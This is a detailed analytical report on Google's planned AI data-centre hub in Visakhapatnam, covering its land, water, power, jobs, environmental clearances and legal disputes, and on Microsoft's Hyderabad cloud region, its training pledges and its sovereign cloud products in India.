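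The plan covers assembly but not chip-making, which requires far more expensive factories. Local assembly is still useful because a finished AI rack can weigh more than a tonne and contains pipes and cables that can come loose on a long journey. It is easier to ship the parts and test the complete rack near its destination. The plant could also help local suppliers join the project. At the groundbreaking in April, Google promised to look to local companies first for important infrastructure work and held a conference for suppliers with the state.

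*Andhra Pradesh government allots 91 acres for logistics park* (Peri, 2026) reported in July that the state had approved a 91.38-acre site for the logistics hub later included in the December announcement. The site is at a village north of the city, spelled Kanamam in July and Kananam in December. The developer is Ecobox, which Google chose as its preferred partner. Three warehouse blocks will provide about 1.5 million square feet of storage for Google's equipment and, according to the December announcement, for other companies too.

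Ecobox's plan also includes a 242,000-square-foot block for light manufacturing. The New Indian Express also called Google's rack plant "light manufacturing", so the plant may well go there, although neither article makes the connection.

Ecobox appears to be paying the ₹1,008 crore ($112 million) cost of the logistics park, so the park adds little, if anything, to what Google has promised to spend. Google plans to use the space in phases, subject to final agreements, and has the right of first refusal if Ecobox sells. If Google doesn't need the later phases, Ecobox may lease or sell them to others.

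The third addition is an energy programme that Google will fund for three years. Working with the local electricity distributor and a state energy research centre, the programme will pay for battery storage. It will also support training in running solar plants and batteries, as well as clean-energy projects meant to lower electricity bills. Batteries can store solar power at midday and release it in the evening, when demand is high and the panels produce nothing. Google had mentioned storage when it first announced the hub, so the new information is mainly who will carry out the work and for how long.

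Google also promised to train teachers to use its Gemini models and clinicians at the city's King George Hospital to use AI. NYOOOZ's *Google’s Andhra Pradesh plan adds an AI equipment facility and logistics campus* (2026) points out that the announced facilities and programmes are still planned, and that none of the facilities is operating yet.

### What Google intends to run there

Google plans to use the hub for its own products and for cloud customers. In the interview Dhruvaraj published in October 2026, Smith listed Search, Gemini, Maps, YouTube, and voice and translation services. *Airtel plans $1 billion investment in Nxtra* reported that the hub would hold Google's TPUs, to train and run large models. The hub will depend less on Indian demand if Google uses more of it for training.

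As a medical example, Smith cited Google's work with Aravind Eye Hospital on software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. He argued that the clinical research is done and that computing infrastructure must now grow so that hundreds of hospitals can offer the screening. The medical benefit could be large, but this is a weak argument for a gigawatt of computing because analysing a photograph of a retina takes little computing power by the standards of modern AI. A shortage of cameras, trained staff or follow-up treatment is more likely to limit such a programme.

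The case for Indian-language services is stronger. India has 22 officially recognised languages, and Smith said more computing capacity would help developers build voice tools for everyday use in all of them. He cited the Indian start-up Sarvam AI, which uses Gemma, a family of Google models that anyone can download and adapt. Voice software may have to recognise speech, produce an answer and turn it into sound within about a second, so the user's distance from the data centre matters more than it does for a written chatbot. Many models also break text in Indian scripts into more pieces than the equivalent English, which makes each answer slower and more expensive to produce.

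Developers can already use Google's cloud regions in Mumbai and Delhi, and because Gemma is downloadable, a company such as Sarvam can run it on another provider's machines. The hub should make computing more plentiful, and perhaps cheaper, but it won't by itself supply the recordings and text needed to train a good model of a less widely spoken language.

Smith also suggested that local infrastructure would reduce buffering on YouTube. The improvement is likely to be small for popular videos, because Google already keeps copies of them on servers inside Indian internet providers' networks, often closer to viewers than Visakhapatnam is.

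## Objections in Visakhapatnam: land, water, power and jobs

Opposition to the hub began within days of the state's approval. By 18 October 2025, the Human Rights Forum, a self-financed civil rights group, was warning of an environmental and economic disaster. It demanded that the state publish its agreements with Google and Adani (Groundxero, *Google-Adani Data Centre in Vizag a Looming Environmental and Economic Disaster*, 2025).

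By the summer of 2026 the campaign had grown to include street protests. A Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026), described activists and children marching through the city with banners reading "We cannot drink data". The gatherings have been small, but police have discouraged people from attending, so turnout is a poor measure of opposition. On 27 July police detained Communist politicians who were on their way to meet farmers at Tarluvada. On 6 August Reuters quoted the state government as calling such protests a "democratic right". On 9 August police objected to a gathering of about 25 people on the beach road, according to The News Minute's *HRF condemns Vizag police curbs on campaigns against hyperscale data centres*.

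### Land

The land dispute is sharpest at Tarluvada. Andhra Pradesh declared its acquisition of 308 acres there complete in February 2026 and has handed over 266.6 of them for the project, according to Potnuru Yasaswini's *Tarluvada IT Hub* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the project. In the 1970s the state had given some of this land to landless Dalit households, about two acres each. Dalits are the castes at the bottom of the traditional hierarchy, and others had long kept them from owning land. A 1977 law barred the families from selling these plots, known as D-patta land, to keep richer buyers from acquiring them.

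Estimates of how much Dalit land the project took range from 110 to 204 acres, probably because they count different things. One breakdown of the 308 acres lists 110.6 acres of D-patta land, 89 acres that people occupied without title, 102 vacant acres and 7 unclaimed ones. Arab News' *Local fears mount as construction begins on Google’s India AI hub* attributes 200 acres to Dalit families, which is roughly the sum of the first two categories. The research group Land Conflict Watch also combines D-patta and unrecorded land in its figure of 204 acres. Families without title have a weaker claim to compensation.

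The state first offered ₹17 lakh an acre for D-patta land and raised this to ₹20 lakh after farmers objected. Payouts were reportedly two and a half times the new rate, or ₹50 lakh an acre ($56,000). Some villagers say the state then cut the payment to ₹40 lakh and offered a fifth of an acre of land in place of the other ₹10 lakh. This values the replacement land at the same ₹50 lakh an acre, but whether the trade is fair depends on where the plots are and whether the families receive them.

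AFP interviewed one of the sellers, Chandala Sadamma (*Google faces backlash against India data centre*, New Vision, 2026). She received more than $82,000 for two acres of mango and cashew trees, or about $41,000 an acre, close to the lower rate. The payment was nearly 30 times India's annual GDP per person, but Sadamma still resented the sale and said the company had taken the land "without showing any respect".

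The rest of the package includes an outsourced job, a shop in a shopping complex and a three-cent housing plot of about 1,300 square feet, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Land acquisition for Google picks up in Tarluwada*. The state told AFP that it is also building and handing over new homes for people who lived on the site. Some families have gained something they wanted. Jacobin's *The Human Cost of Google's AI Expansion* (2026), which is sympathetic to the farmers, pictured one woman outside the house her family was building with its compensation.

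But cash doesn't easily replace a farm. An orchard produces food and income every year and can be left to the children, whereas a shop needs customers and an outsourced job can end. Buying another farm nearby has also become harder. The local head of a property developers' association told AFP that land prices had risen by more than 45% on average since the city unveiled its development plans. At those prices, the same money buys about 30% less land.

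Officials and local politicians describe the sales as voluntary. The area's state legislator told Deccan Chronicle that more than 60% of the farmers had submitted consent documents by the time payments began. The village head, who belongs to Chief Minister Naidu's party, said all but four or five were willing to sell. Pyla Kondamma and Relli Ramakrishna, two Dalit women who led the resistance, told BehanBox, an Indian news site about women's lives, that the state had deceived them.

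Both accounts may be accurate. Indian governments can compulsorily acquire land for a public purpose, so a farmer who signed may have accepted the best available terms for a sale that seemed inevitable.

The dispute at the Adavivaram campus is over 160 acres that belong to the Simhachalam temple, a prominent Hindu shrine. A state agency allotted the land in April 2026 and then leased it to an Adani company, according to The News Minute's *Google-Adani data centre*. Objectors want the land returned to the temple. The state says it leased the land and did not transfer ownership.

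### Water

Visakhapatnam was short of water before Google arrived. By the government's figures, the city receives 410 million litres a day and needs 480 million, a shortfall of about 15%, and rationing is common.

Alexander Smith told AFP that Google's own assessment "pointed to pressure on the local watershed", and that the company therefore chose "advanced air cooling" over water cooling from the start (*Power, water, jobs*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

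The two methods differ in how they release heat outdoors. In a typical evaporative system, water carries heat from the servers to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. Evaporating a litre absorbs about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a tower can remove a lot of heat with little electricity. But the evaporated water is lost, and operators must regularly drain some of the remaining water to stop salts from building up.

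An air-cooled system works like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air over sealed pipes, cooling the liquid inside, which then recirculates. The system can still use liquid to carry heat away from the chips indoors, as most recent AI racks do, because a closed loop needs little topping up.

A hub drawing one gigawatt would lose about 36 million litres of water a day if it removed all its heat by evaporation, equal to half the city's present shortfall. The environmental papers for the three campuses list a combined fresh-water requirement of about 0.7 million litres a day, less than 0.2% of what the city needs, for uses such as toilets, washing and gardens. Air cooling therefore answers most of the objection about the quantity of water, provided Google sticks to it.

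Cooling with radiators uses more electricity than cooling with evaporative towers. A radiator cannot cool liquid below the temperature of the outside air, while a tower can get close to the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that evaporation can reach. At 35°C and 60% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 28°C. When the servers need cooler liquid than radiators can supply, the operator has to run chillers, whose compressors use much more power than fans.

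Google gives up less on this humid coast than it would in a desert, where the gap between the two temperatures can exceed 15 degrees. Some recent AI chips also tolerate coolant above 40°C, so they may seldom need chillers. But for a gigawatt of computing, every extra 5% of electricity adds 50 megawatts, some of which may come from power stations that themselves evaporate fresh water.

Air cooling is already common in India. None of Amazon's data centres in the country currently uses water for cooling, according to a company statement published by BHRRC, which collects companies' replies to human rights complaints.

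In a May 2026 letter about the 512-megawatt Adavivaram campus, the Human Rights Forum called the stated water requirement of 307,000 litres a day, including recycled water, "implausible by orders of magnitude". That figure is far too low for evaporative cooling, which would need about 18 million litres a day at full load. Air cooling would explain it, but the forum found that the developer's environmental management plan did not describe any cooling system. The plan therefore lacked the most important fact about the campus's water use when the state appraised the project.

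The source of the water is also in dispute. The state told Reuters that the data centres will not use rural or residential supplies, but the papers for all three campuses name the state's rural water supply service as the source. Nara Lokesh, the state's technology minister, has promised that homes will always get water before data centres, but the campaign group Green Visakha points to another promise, of a "guaranteed" supply to the project for 20 years. Both promises can be kept only if the state finds more water or the hub needs very little.

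Opponents also object to the location of the Adavivaram site, which air cooling does not address. The site is uphill from the Mudasarlova reservoir, one of the city's sources of drinking water, and only 120 metres from it, according to Human Rights Forum's *Rescind Environmental Clearance for Vizag Hyperscale Data Center at Adavivaram-Mudasarlova*. A former city councillor, Boddu Ganga Rao, argues in a legal appeal that excavation could block seven streams that feed the reservoir. The state replies that the project will not draw water from the reservoir, but this does not address the streams.

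### What the 120% promise covers

Google has also promised to replenish 120% of the fresh water it consumes by 2030. Companies usually do this by paying for projects such as restoring wetlands, repairing leaking pipes or helping farmers irrigate more efficiently, then estimating how much water each one saves or returns to the ground. Consumption means the water a site takes minus what it returns, so treated water returned to a river doesn't count.

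Google's promise to replenish water applies "across our operations", not to each site, so the company could meet it with projects in other countries while consuming more than it replenishes in Visakhapatnam. The first phase of the hub should open about two years before the 2030 deadline, so it could operate for that long before the promise has to be met. An annual total can also balance even if the hub takes water during a dry season when the projects return none.

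The choice of cooling matters more at this hub than Google's promise to replenish water. If all the fresh water listed in the environmental papers counted as consumed, the hub would use about 250 million litres a year, and Google would have to replenish about 300 million. That yearly amount is less than the city needs in a single day. Smith went further when he told AFP that the watershed "must be better off for our being here", but he did not explain how anyone would measure that.

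### Power

Google does not disclose the electrical capacity of individual sites, but much of it appears in the environmental papers. They repeat Raiden's 2025 power requests for Tarluvada and Rambilli and raise the Adavivaram figure from 465 to 512 megawatts. The total is still about twice the gigawatt that Google announced.

Human Rights Forum argues in *Suspend Environmental Clearances to Hyperscale Data Parks* that the project has quietly doubled, because the papers for Tarluvada and Rambilli each describe a one-gigawatt data centre. The power figures don't support this reading, since neither Rambilli's 697 megawatts of grid power nor Tarluvada's 929 megawatts could run a one-gigawatt data centre.

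The backup generators also suggest a smaller load. Plans for the three campuses include about 460 diesel generators with a combined capacity of 1,250 megawatts. Data-centre operators normally install enough backup to keep all their important equipment running, so the expected load is probably nearer one gigawatt than two. But some AI training can stop during a blackout, and Google may not intend to back up that part of the load. Either way, the capacity figures in the papers the state approved are inconsistent.

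Tarluvada and Rambilli would store 2.5 million litres of diesel for generators, whose exhaust contains soot and nitrogen oxides. Operators usually run the generators only for tests and power cuts, so the harm depends on how reliable the grid is. The Human Rights Forum says nobody has assessed the effect on air quality.

Google's promise to pay for the hub's grid connections protects other customers from part of the cost, but it doesn't add to the electricity supply. Smith told AFP that where power is short, Google will either develop more or not build. Google's planned clean-energy projects would help if they can also supply power at night.

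The state plans six nuclear reactors of 1.2 gigawatts each, 7.2 gigawatts in all. Large reactors usually take well over five years to build, so these cannot supply the hub's first phase in 2028. Their combined capacity would also fall short of the data centres planned near Visakhapatnam. The government has announced agreements for about nine gigawatts of them, of which Google's hub is a small part.

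### Jobs

Andhra Pradesh expects the project to generate 188,000 "direct and indirect" jobs, while Google expects it to support about 4,200 jobs during construction and hundreds of specialist jobs once the hub is running.

The environmental papers list 575 permanent jobs at Tarluvada and 650 at Rambilli, and the Human Rights Forum puts the total for all three campuses at 1,725.

| Type of job | Number | Source of the figure |
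|---|---|---|
| Construction, temporary | About 4,200 | Google |
| Permanent, on site | "Hundreds" | Google |
| Permanent, on site | 1,725 | Company documents, cited by the Human Rights Forum |
| Direct and indirect together | 188,000 | State government |

Even 1,725 is high compared with staffing at existing data centres. In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, the state legislature's auditors found in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 50 people full time. At that rate, the three Visakhapatnam campuses, with a planned floor area of about 4.5 million square feet, would employ about 900. Indian sites may well hire more guards, cleaners and technicians because wages are lower. Comparing by electrical capacity instead of floor area gives an even lower estimate. Meta expected to employ about 500 people when it announced its Louisiana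 data centre, which it has since planned at more than two gigawatts.

At least 182,000 of the state's 188,000 jobs must therefore be indirect, more than 100 for every permanent post on site. Indirect jobs are those at suppliers, and often also those in shops and services where workers spend their wages. Economists estimate them with models whose results vary widely with the assumptions. The state may also be counting work at companies anywhere in Andhra Pradesh that use Google's cloud services.

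Google's estimate of the economic benefit makes the state's figure of 188,000 jobs harder to believe. The company expects the data centre to generate $688 million of local economic activity a year. That is about $3,700 per job, which would have to cover profits and materials as well as wages. Either most of the jobs would be poorly paid, or the state is counting many that have little to do with the hub.

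Gutta Rohith of the Human Rights Forum told AFP that the region needs "labour-intensive industries". This is a fair objection to data centres, where most of the spending goes on machines. It applies less to the rack-assembly plant Google announced in December 2026, because assembly needs more workers, and more of them could come from nearby villages.

### How the state cleared the three campuses

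Indian law sorts projects by their likely environmental impact. Category A projects need clearance from the central environment ministry, and Category B projects from a state authority. Within Category B, only B1 projects require a full environmental impact assessment and public consultation; B2 projects are exempt from both.

All three campuses were approved as B2 building projects, a category for buildings with less than 150,000 square metres of floor space. Tarluvada and Rambilli each have about 149,000. The classification does not depend on electricity use, so a data centre that draws as much power as a large city can qualify as an ordinary construction project.

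Clearance for the Tarluvada and Rambilli campuses took nine days. According to The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*, the Adani companies applied on 9 April 2026, an expert committee discussed the proposals on 10 April, and the state authority granted clearance on 18 April, ten days before the groundbreaking. On 17 April the state government had issued an order promising to "facilitate" any wildlife clearance the three sites needed. A committee could hardly have examined two campuses of this size in a day, though the state denies rushing the project.

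The objectors' main legal argument concerns the Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary, home to leopards and pangolins. They argue that under the impact-assessment rules, any Category B project within 10 kilometres of a protected area must move up to Category A. The developer measured Adavivaram as 860 metres from the sanctuary and Tarluvada as 1.5 kilometres from it. The state told Reuters that the site is farther away than the law requires. The developer notes in its plan that Adavivaram lies outside the sanctuary's eco-sensitive zone, a buffer with its own restrictions. The Human Rights Forum replies that the 10-kilometre distance is measured from the sanctuary, not from the buffer. The outcome may depend on whether the rule applies to projects that qualify as buildings.

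Nearly 90% of the Tarluvada site falls within a reserve forest, according to its clearance, but the clearance relies on a national survey map that shows no forest there. The district forest officer had no objection. E.A.S. Sarma, a retired senior official who campaigns on the environment, argues that a map alone isn't enough to decide whether land counts as forest.

### The demand for a moratorium

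The objectors' demands have grown with the number of projects. In October 2025 the Human Rights Forum asked for documents. In April 2026 it called for a halt to construction at Tarluvada and Rambilli until the state carried out full assessments and held public hearings. After the state cleared Adavivaram on 10 June, it also demanded a study of the combined effects of all the region's data centres before any more clearances. By October, activists wanted a moratorium on new data centres across Andhra Pradesh until independent environmental and social assessments were made public. Sarma also wants an independent water audit.

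Some assessments do exist, but not the ones the objectors want:

| Assessment | Does it exist? | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's studies of water, power, ecology and noise | Yes, according to Google | Apparently not; Smith disclosed one finding on water |
| Developers' environmental management plans | Yes, for all three campuses | The Human Rights Forum has examined them |
| Full environmental impact assessment with public hearings | No; Category B2 does not require one | – |
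| Study of the combined effects of the region's data centres | No, according to the Human Rights Forum | – |

Google says it carries out independent assessments 12 to 24 months before a project begins. If so, it could answer much of the criticism by publishing those for Visakhapatnam. Residents could see from the water study whether the company considered the streams above the reservoir. The noise study matters because air cooling on this scale needs many fans. Google has promised sound-dampening measures, but residents have no figures to check them against.

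A combined study is easier to justify than stopping Google's hub alone, because each developer can truthfully show that its own campus takes a small share of the region's water, but nobody adds up the shares. A statewide moratorium would delay many projects, including some with few local effects. Pausing only new clearances around Visakhapatnam would address the main concern and delay fewer projects.

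### Court cases and a local election

The objectors have taken their case to two courts. In the Andhra Pradesh High Court, Bolisetty Satyanarayana, an activist with the water campaign Jal Biradari, is challenging the environmental clearance and the allotment of the temple land. He wants construction to stop until the state completes comprehensive studies. Pratap's *Google-Adani data centre will not affect environment* reports that on 24 August the state's lawyer told the judges the government was taking "due care" to protect the environment. The case was still before the court in mid-September.

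The other court is the National Green Tribunal, which specialises in environmental disputes. The Human Rights Forum had filed three cases there by August, arguing that the state never properly assessed the effect of drawing water from a rural drinking-water scheme. Ganga Rao then appealed to the tribunal against the Adavivaram clearance. Thyagarajan reported in *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance* that the tribunal asked the central government in October to respond, and set the next hearing for 26 October.

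Neither court appears to have halted construction by early December 2026. The tribunal decided 119 appeals between January and June 2026, and environmental parties won none of theirs, according to Hindustan Times' *0% success rate for environmental parties in NGT appeals from Jan-June* (2026). Delay favours the developers, because a court is less likely to order a fresh assessment of a site once the buildings are up.

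Opponents of another data centre have had more success in elections. Two farmers won seats at Bhogapuram in local elections on 4 and 5 November by campaigning against a data centre that the Indian conglomerate Reliance plans there, according to Meenakshi and Singaravel in *From US midterms to AP local body polls*. Both stood as independents, and no political party would take up the issue. Activists also tried to raise it in Visakhapatnam's city election. Local councillors can make a project politically awkward, but the state government controls the land and the environmental clearances.

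## Microsoft: a cloud region in Hyderabad, training and sovereign cloud

Microsoft's largest data-centre project in India opened to customers in August 2026, about two years before Google expects to switch on the first phase of its Visakhapatnam hub. But Microsoft planned the project long before it pledged $17.5 billion, and part of that pledge is for other things.

### What the pledge contains

Microsoft did not say in December 2025 how it would split the $17.5 billion between infrastructure, training and running costs. The company expects to finish spending its earlier $3 billion by the end of 2026, so the two pledges overlap for a year. If Microsoft spread both evenly, it would spend about $5.9 billion in India in 2026 and $4.4 billion a year from 2027 to 2029.

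Training is probably the smallest part of Microsoft's pledge. The company has promised to train 20 million people in AI skills by 2030, and in December 2025 it had 14.4 million left to train. At $10 per person, a plausible price for a short online course, training them would cost $144 million, less than 1% of the pledge. At $100 per person, which might cover some classroom teaching, it would cost $1.4 billion, or 8%.

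Running costs are probably much larger, because they include the pay of Microsoft's staff in India, estimated earlier at roughly $4.4 billion. Subtracting that and either figure for training leaves $12 to 13 billion to cover the data centres' construction, equipment, electricity and maintenance.

### The Hyderabad region

Microsoft's new cloud region, India South Central, has three availability zones and has been open to all customers since 6 August 2026. Microsoft formally launched the region on 21 September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Launches Cloud Region in Hyderabad* (2026). Three days later, Telangana's state IT minister, D. Sridhar Babu, inaugurated the region's site at Chandanvelly, outside Hyderabad, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Opens India South Central Data Centre In Telangana* (2026).

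Microsoft describes the Hyderabad region as its largest in India, about twice the size of Eden Gardens, the cricket stadium in Kolkata. Neither the December announcement nor the one in August gives its capacity in megawatts, so it can't be compared with Google's planned gigawatt. The region may take years to reach full size. In 2022 Anant Maheshwari, then president of Microsoft India, said it would "not be largest from Day 1" but would become so over time (Analytics India Magazine's *Microsoft India to set up its largest data centre region in Hyderabad*).

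Microsoft (2022) announced the region in March 2022, almost four years before the $17.5 billion pledge, and Analytics India Magazine reported then that it would operate from 2025. The Next Web (2026) nevertheless called it the first capacity delivered against the pledge and said it had arrived on schedule. The region did meet the mid-2026 target that Microsoft gave in December 2025.

The construction plans also predate the pledge. Microsoft estimated in April 2024 that building would take 22.4 million hours of work (Microsoft, 2024), and it gave the same figure in October 2025 for three new data centres around Hyderabad (Microsoft, 2025). The buildings would probably have opened in 2026 without the December announcement. Microsoft may have used the new money to buy some of the servers inside them, and it can use the money for later expansion.

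Those 22.4 million hours equal a year's work for about 9,000 people at 48 hours a week. Microsoft expected construction to provide more than 5,490 jobs at its peak. A finished building typically employs about 50 people, working in shifts, so most of the jobs will end when construction does, as at Visakhapatnam.

Microsoft chose air-cooled chillers for the region and says they will use no water for cooling, though they need more electricity. It has signed long-term agreements connected to more than 1,000 megawatts of new solar, wind and hybrid projects in India, of which over 630 megawatts is already operating. Solar and wind farms produce well below their rated power on average. If these projects averaged a quarter to a third of theirs, 1,000 megawatts of capacity would generate as much electricity in a year as a plant running constantly at 250 to 330 megawatts. Whether that would cover Microsoft's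 Indian data centres depends on how much electricity they use.

At the inauguration, Sridhar Babu set a much larger goal for Telangana of 5 GW of data-centre capacity by 2029, with about $30 billion of potential investment. The state has just over 300 MW in operation and 2 GW under development. Its target is more than three-quarters of the 6.5 GW projected for all of India by the end of the decade. The investment figure also looks too low, because at the price Adani quotes for Google's hub, the buildings for the additional 4.7 GW would cost about $38 billion, not counting servers.

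### Which regions Microsoft already had

Microsoft has given two different lists of its older Indian regions. In December 2025 it wrote that it would keep expanding "three existing operational data center regions in Chennai, Hyderabad and Pune". In August 2026 it listed its four regions as Pune, Chennai, Mumbai and the new one in Hyderabad (Microsoft, 2026).

The August list is the right one for cloud regions that customers can choose. Microsoft opened regions in Pune, Chennai and Mumbai in 2015, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft adds new availability zones to India Central Azure cloud region*, and Microsoft's 2022 announcement named the same three. Before the new region opened, Microsoft's *Azure regions list*, a technical page for customers, included Mumbai but not Hyderabad. The December text is also inconsistent, because it describes the Hyderabad region as not yet open.

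The simplest explanation is that someone at Microsoft wrote Hyderabad instead of Mumbai. But the company had some data-centre staff in Hyderabad well before the region opened. In April 2024 it counted 90 employees at its data centres in the "Hyderabad and Pune regions". The writer may have meant places where Microsoft had data centres, whether or not customers could use them yet. That would explain why Hyderabad is on the list, but not why Mumbai is missing.

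IndBiz, an Indian government site, also mixed up the regions. In January 2025 it listed South-Central India among Azure's operating regions, 19 months before that region opened. The mix-up doesn't affect customers, who can use all four regions, but it leaves some doubt about whether Microsoft plans to expand its Mumbai region. Expansion in Pune seems more likely, since Microsoft bought a 16-acre plot there in 2024, according to iTnews Asia's *Microsoft to invest US$3 billion in AI and cloud computing in India*.

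### What a fourth region adds

The main gain for customers is a second Indian region with availability zones. Of the three older regions, only Pune had them.

A bank can keep its accounts database in two Pune zones and write each payment to both before confirming it. If one zone loses power, the other has every transaction. Telangana Today's *Microsoft unveils Azure Cloud availability zones in central India* (2021) reported that the Pune zones allow up to 99.99% uptime, which permits about 53 minutes of downtime a year.

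Zones in one city don't help if a flood or a network fault disables the whole region. To keep running, a bank then needs a copy of its data in another city. Pune and Hyderabad are about 500 kilometres apart, so waiting for both to record a payment would add at least five milliseconds. Many companies therefore let the distant copy run slightly behind and accept that they might lose the last few seconds of data in a disaster.

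A customer running systems in Pune could already keep a backup copy in Chennai or Mumbai, but those regions have no availability zones. If Pune failed, the customer might have had to run there for days, and a second failure could have taken the service down. Hyderabad has zones, so the customer keeps the same protection after moving its work. HDFC Bank plans to use the new region as a backup for the systems it runs in Pune.

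Hyderabad also adds capacity, which HDFC expects to help with its AI work. Faster responses are a smaller benefit, since moving a service from Pune to Hyderabad saves a user in Hyderabad about five milliseconds a round trip, which few people would notice. Customers could already keep two copies of their data inside India without the Hyderabad region.

Microsoft's first named customers for the region were Adani Group, the lender Bajaj Finserv, HDFC Bank and the payments company PB Pay. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Launches Hyderabad Cloud Region* described them as "already using" it, but Bajaj's technology chief looked forward to using it, and Srushti Adani of Adani Digital Lab said only that her group had access. The customers may only have been testing the region at that point. Microsoft also says services will become available there "over time", so a customer using the Pune region has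 to check that Hyderabad offers the same services before relying on it as a backup.

Microsoft says its fourth region gives it the largest hyperscale cloud presence in India. It has the most regions, since Amazon and Google have two each, but Microsoft also has two if only regions with availability zones are counted. Comparing computing power would require capacity figures for all three companies.

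### AI features for informal workers

Microsoft's December announcement also included work on two labour ministry platforms. e-Shram, which opened in 2021, is a national register of informal workers, such as farm labourers, domestic staff and builders. It gives each worker an account number and connects workers to 18 welfare schemes. The National Career Service (NCS), which dates from 2015, lists vacancies, job fairs and training courses, according to the government's Press Information Bureau.

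Both run on Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, for their new features. Microsoft listed these as:

- access in several languages;
- job matching, which suggests vacancies that suit a worker;
- automatic writing of résumés;
- forecasts of which skills employers will want;
- personal suggestions for moving into formal employment.

Microsoft did not explain how the matching works. Such systems usually compare a worker's skills, experience and location with the text of each vacancy, then rank the vacancies by fit. The quality of the records limits the accuracy of the ranking. If a worker's entry contains little more than "construction", a language model cannot identify her as a tiler.

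It is unclear how much of this was running in December 2025. Microsoft wrote that both platforms "now offer" the features, but in the same announcement described its "efforts to integrate" them. The next day, 10 December, the Ministry of Labour & Employment (2025) reported signing a memorandum of understanding with the company and wrote mostly about future work. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft To Onboard 15,000 Global Employers To India's National Career Service Platform* (2025) also reported that Microsoft "will partner" with the ministry to add AI chatbots.

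Microsoft expects 310 million workers to benefit, roughly the number registered on e-Shram. Prokerala's *e-Shram portal marks five years with 31.89 crore registrations* (2026) put the total at 318.9 million by August 2026. Many of them may never have opened the site themselves, because most joined through Common Service Centres, local offices where an operator can fill in online forms for them. A résumé writer is also of limited use to a farm labourer who finds work through a contractor. Help with claiming benefits, in the worker's own language, could reach more of them, particularly if the centres' operators use it too.

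When Microsoft and the ministry announced the work, they published no measure of use or results, such as how many people had used a feature, found a job through the matching or claimed a benefit they would otherwise have missed. When Microsoft opened the Hyderabad region eight months later, it repeated its training figures but did not mention either platform.

Microsoft credited e-Shram with contributing to a rise in social protection, from 24% of Indians in 2019 to 64% in 2025. Even if e-Shram did contribute, the rise is not evidence that the AI features work, because Microsoft announced them only at the end of that period. A better test would introduce the features in some districts before others, then compare how many workers found jobs or received benefits in the two groups.

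Another part of the memorandum should be easier to check. According to the ministry's headline, Microsoft would "bring" more than 15,000 employers and partners onto the NCS, but the text below it commits the company only to encouraging them to join. How many join will matter less than how many post vacancies and whether those jobs suit the people on the platform. Microsoft's partners are likely to want office staff and software developers more than builders or domestic workers.

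### Who counts as trained

In January 2025 Microsoft promised to train 10 million Indians in AI skills by 2030. By December it had trained 5.6 million, and it raised the target to 20 million. The programme, ADVANTA(I)GE India, had trained another 2.4 million people in 2024, before the count began, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Invest $3 Billion in Cloud and AI Infrastructure in India*.

Microsoft can meet its doubled target by training people at less than half its 2025 rate. It trained about 500,000 people a month that year and needs 240,000 a month to reach 20 million by the end of 2030. In August 2026, however, the company still gave the total as 5.6 million, though at the 2025 rate it should have been close to 10 million. Microsoft may have reused an old figure, but until it publishes a new one there is no way to tell whether the training slowed down.

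The larger problem is that Microsoft does not define "trained" in any of these announcements. It could mean that someone passed an exam, finished a two-hour online course or just enrolled in one. It is also unclear whether someone who takes three courses counts once or three times. The pace suggests that much of the training is short, because 5.6 million people in 11 months is nearly 17,000 a day.

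Short courses can still be useful. An hour may be enough to show a shopkeeper how to draft a letter with a chatbot and why to check the result. But it won't teach anyone to build or maintain an AI system, so a total that combines people with basic and advanced training is a poor guide to the skills of India's workforce.

The only outcome Microsoft reports is that the programme has "enabled" more than 125,000 people to find jobs or entrepreneurial opportunities. That is 2.2% of those trained. Many of the others may have been students or already had jobs, so this isn't necessarily a bad result. But some of the 125,000 would have found work without the course, and Microsoft does not compare them with similar people who did not take it.

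The labour ministry's memorandum covers AI training for "millions of young people" through DigiSaksham, a programme for job seekers that Microsoft and the ministry were already running in 2022. If those learners also count towards the 20 million, the two promises overlap.

### How the sovereign cloud products work

Microsoft's three sovereignty products for Indian customers differ in what stays in the country: the stored data, the computing done on it, or the system that manages the machines.

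The narrowest option is in-country processing for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other Microsoft office programs. A company that stores all its emails in India may still have some of their text sent abroad. When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a thread, it sends the request and the relevant messages to a language model, which may run in a data centre in another country. With the new option, the model runs in India too.

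Microsoft promised this to customers in India, Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom by the end of 2025, ahead of 11 other countries. It could matter to many businesses, since the Indian IT companies Infosys, TCS, Wipro and LTM have together signed up for more than 400,000 Copilot seats. But the promise applies only "under normal operations", which seems to leave Microsoft free to process requests elsewhere during a failure. It also covers only prompts and responses from models hosted on Azure OpenAI, so answers from models hosted elsewhere may not be covered. A bank whose regulator forbids any transfer abroad would need firmer terms.

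The Sovereign Public Cloud covers a customer's wider use of Azure. It runs in Microsoft's ordinary Indian regions, not in separate data centres, but the customer starts from a template called a Sovereign Landing Zone, which sets up accounts, networks and rules in advance. If the rules allow only Indian regions and an employee tries to create a database in Singapore, Azure blocks the request. Customers could already write such rules themselves, but the template saves them work and makes them less likely to forget one.

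These rules control where data is stored, but not who at Microsoft can access it. For its European systems, Microsoft plans to route its engineers' remote access through the EU, where a local operator can monitor and stop it. In France and Germany, separate clouds under local ownership and control offer Azure services. Microsoft's December announcement for India included no equivalent. Because Microsoft is an American company and runs the machines, a US court can order it to hand over data it controls, even when the data is stored in India.

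The Sovereign Private Cloud gives the customer much more control. Microsoft supplies the Azure Local software, which runs on servers in a building that belongs to the customer or a partner. In the connected version, the customer manages the servers through Microsoft's cloud, but data can stay on them. In the disconnected version, which Microsoft scheduled for early 2026, the management system is also on site, so the servers can keep working without a link to Microsoft.

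| Product | Where data is stored | Where the computing happens | Who runs the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-country Copilot processing | Depends on the customer's separate storage settings | India, under normal operations | Microsoft |
| Sovereign Public Cloud | India, if the customer's rules require it | India, if the customer's rules require it | Microsoft |
| Sovereign Private Cloud, connected | Customer's or partner's site | Same site | Customer or partner, through Microsoft's cloud |
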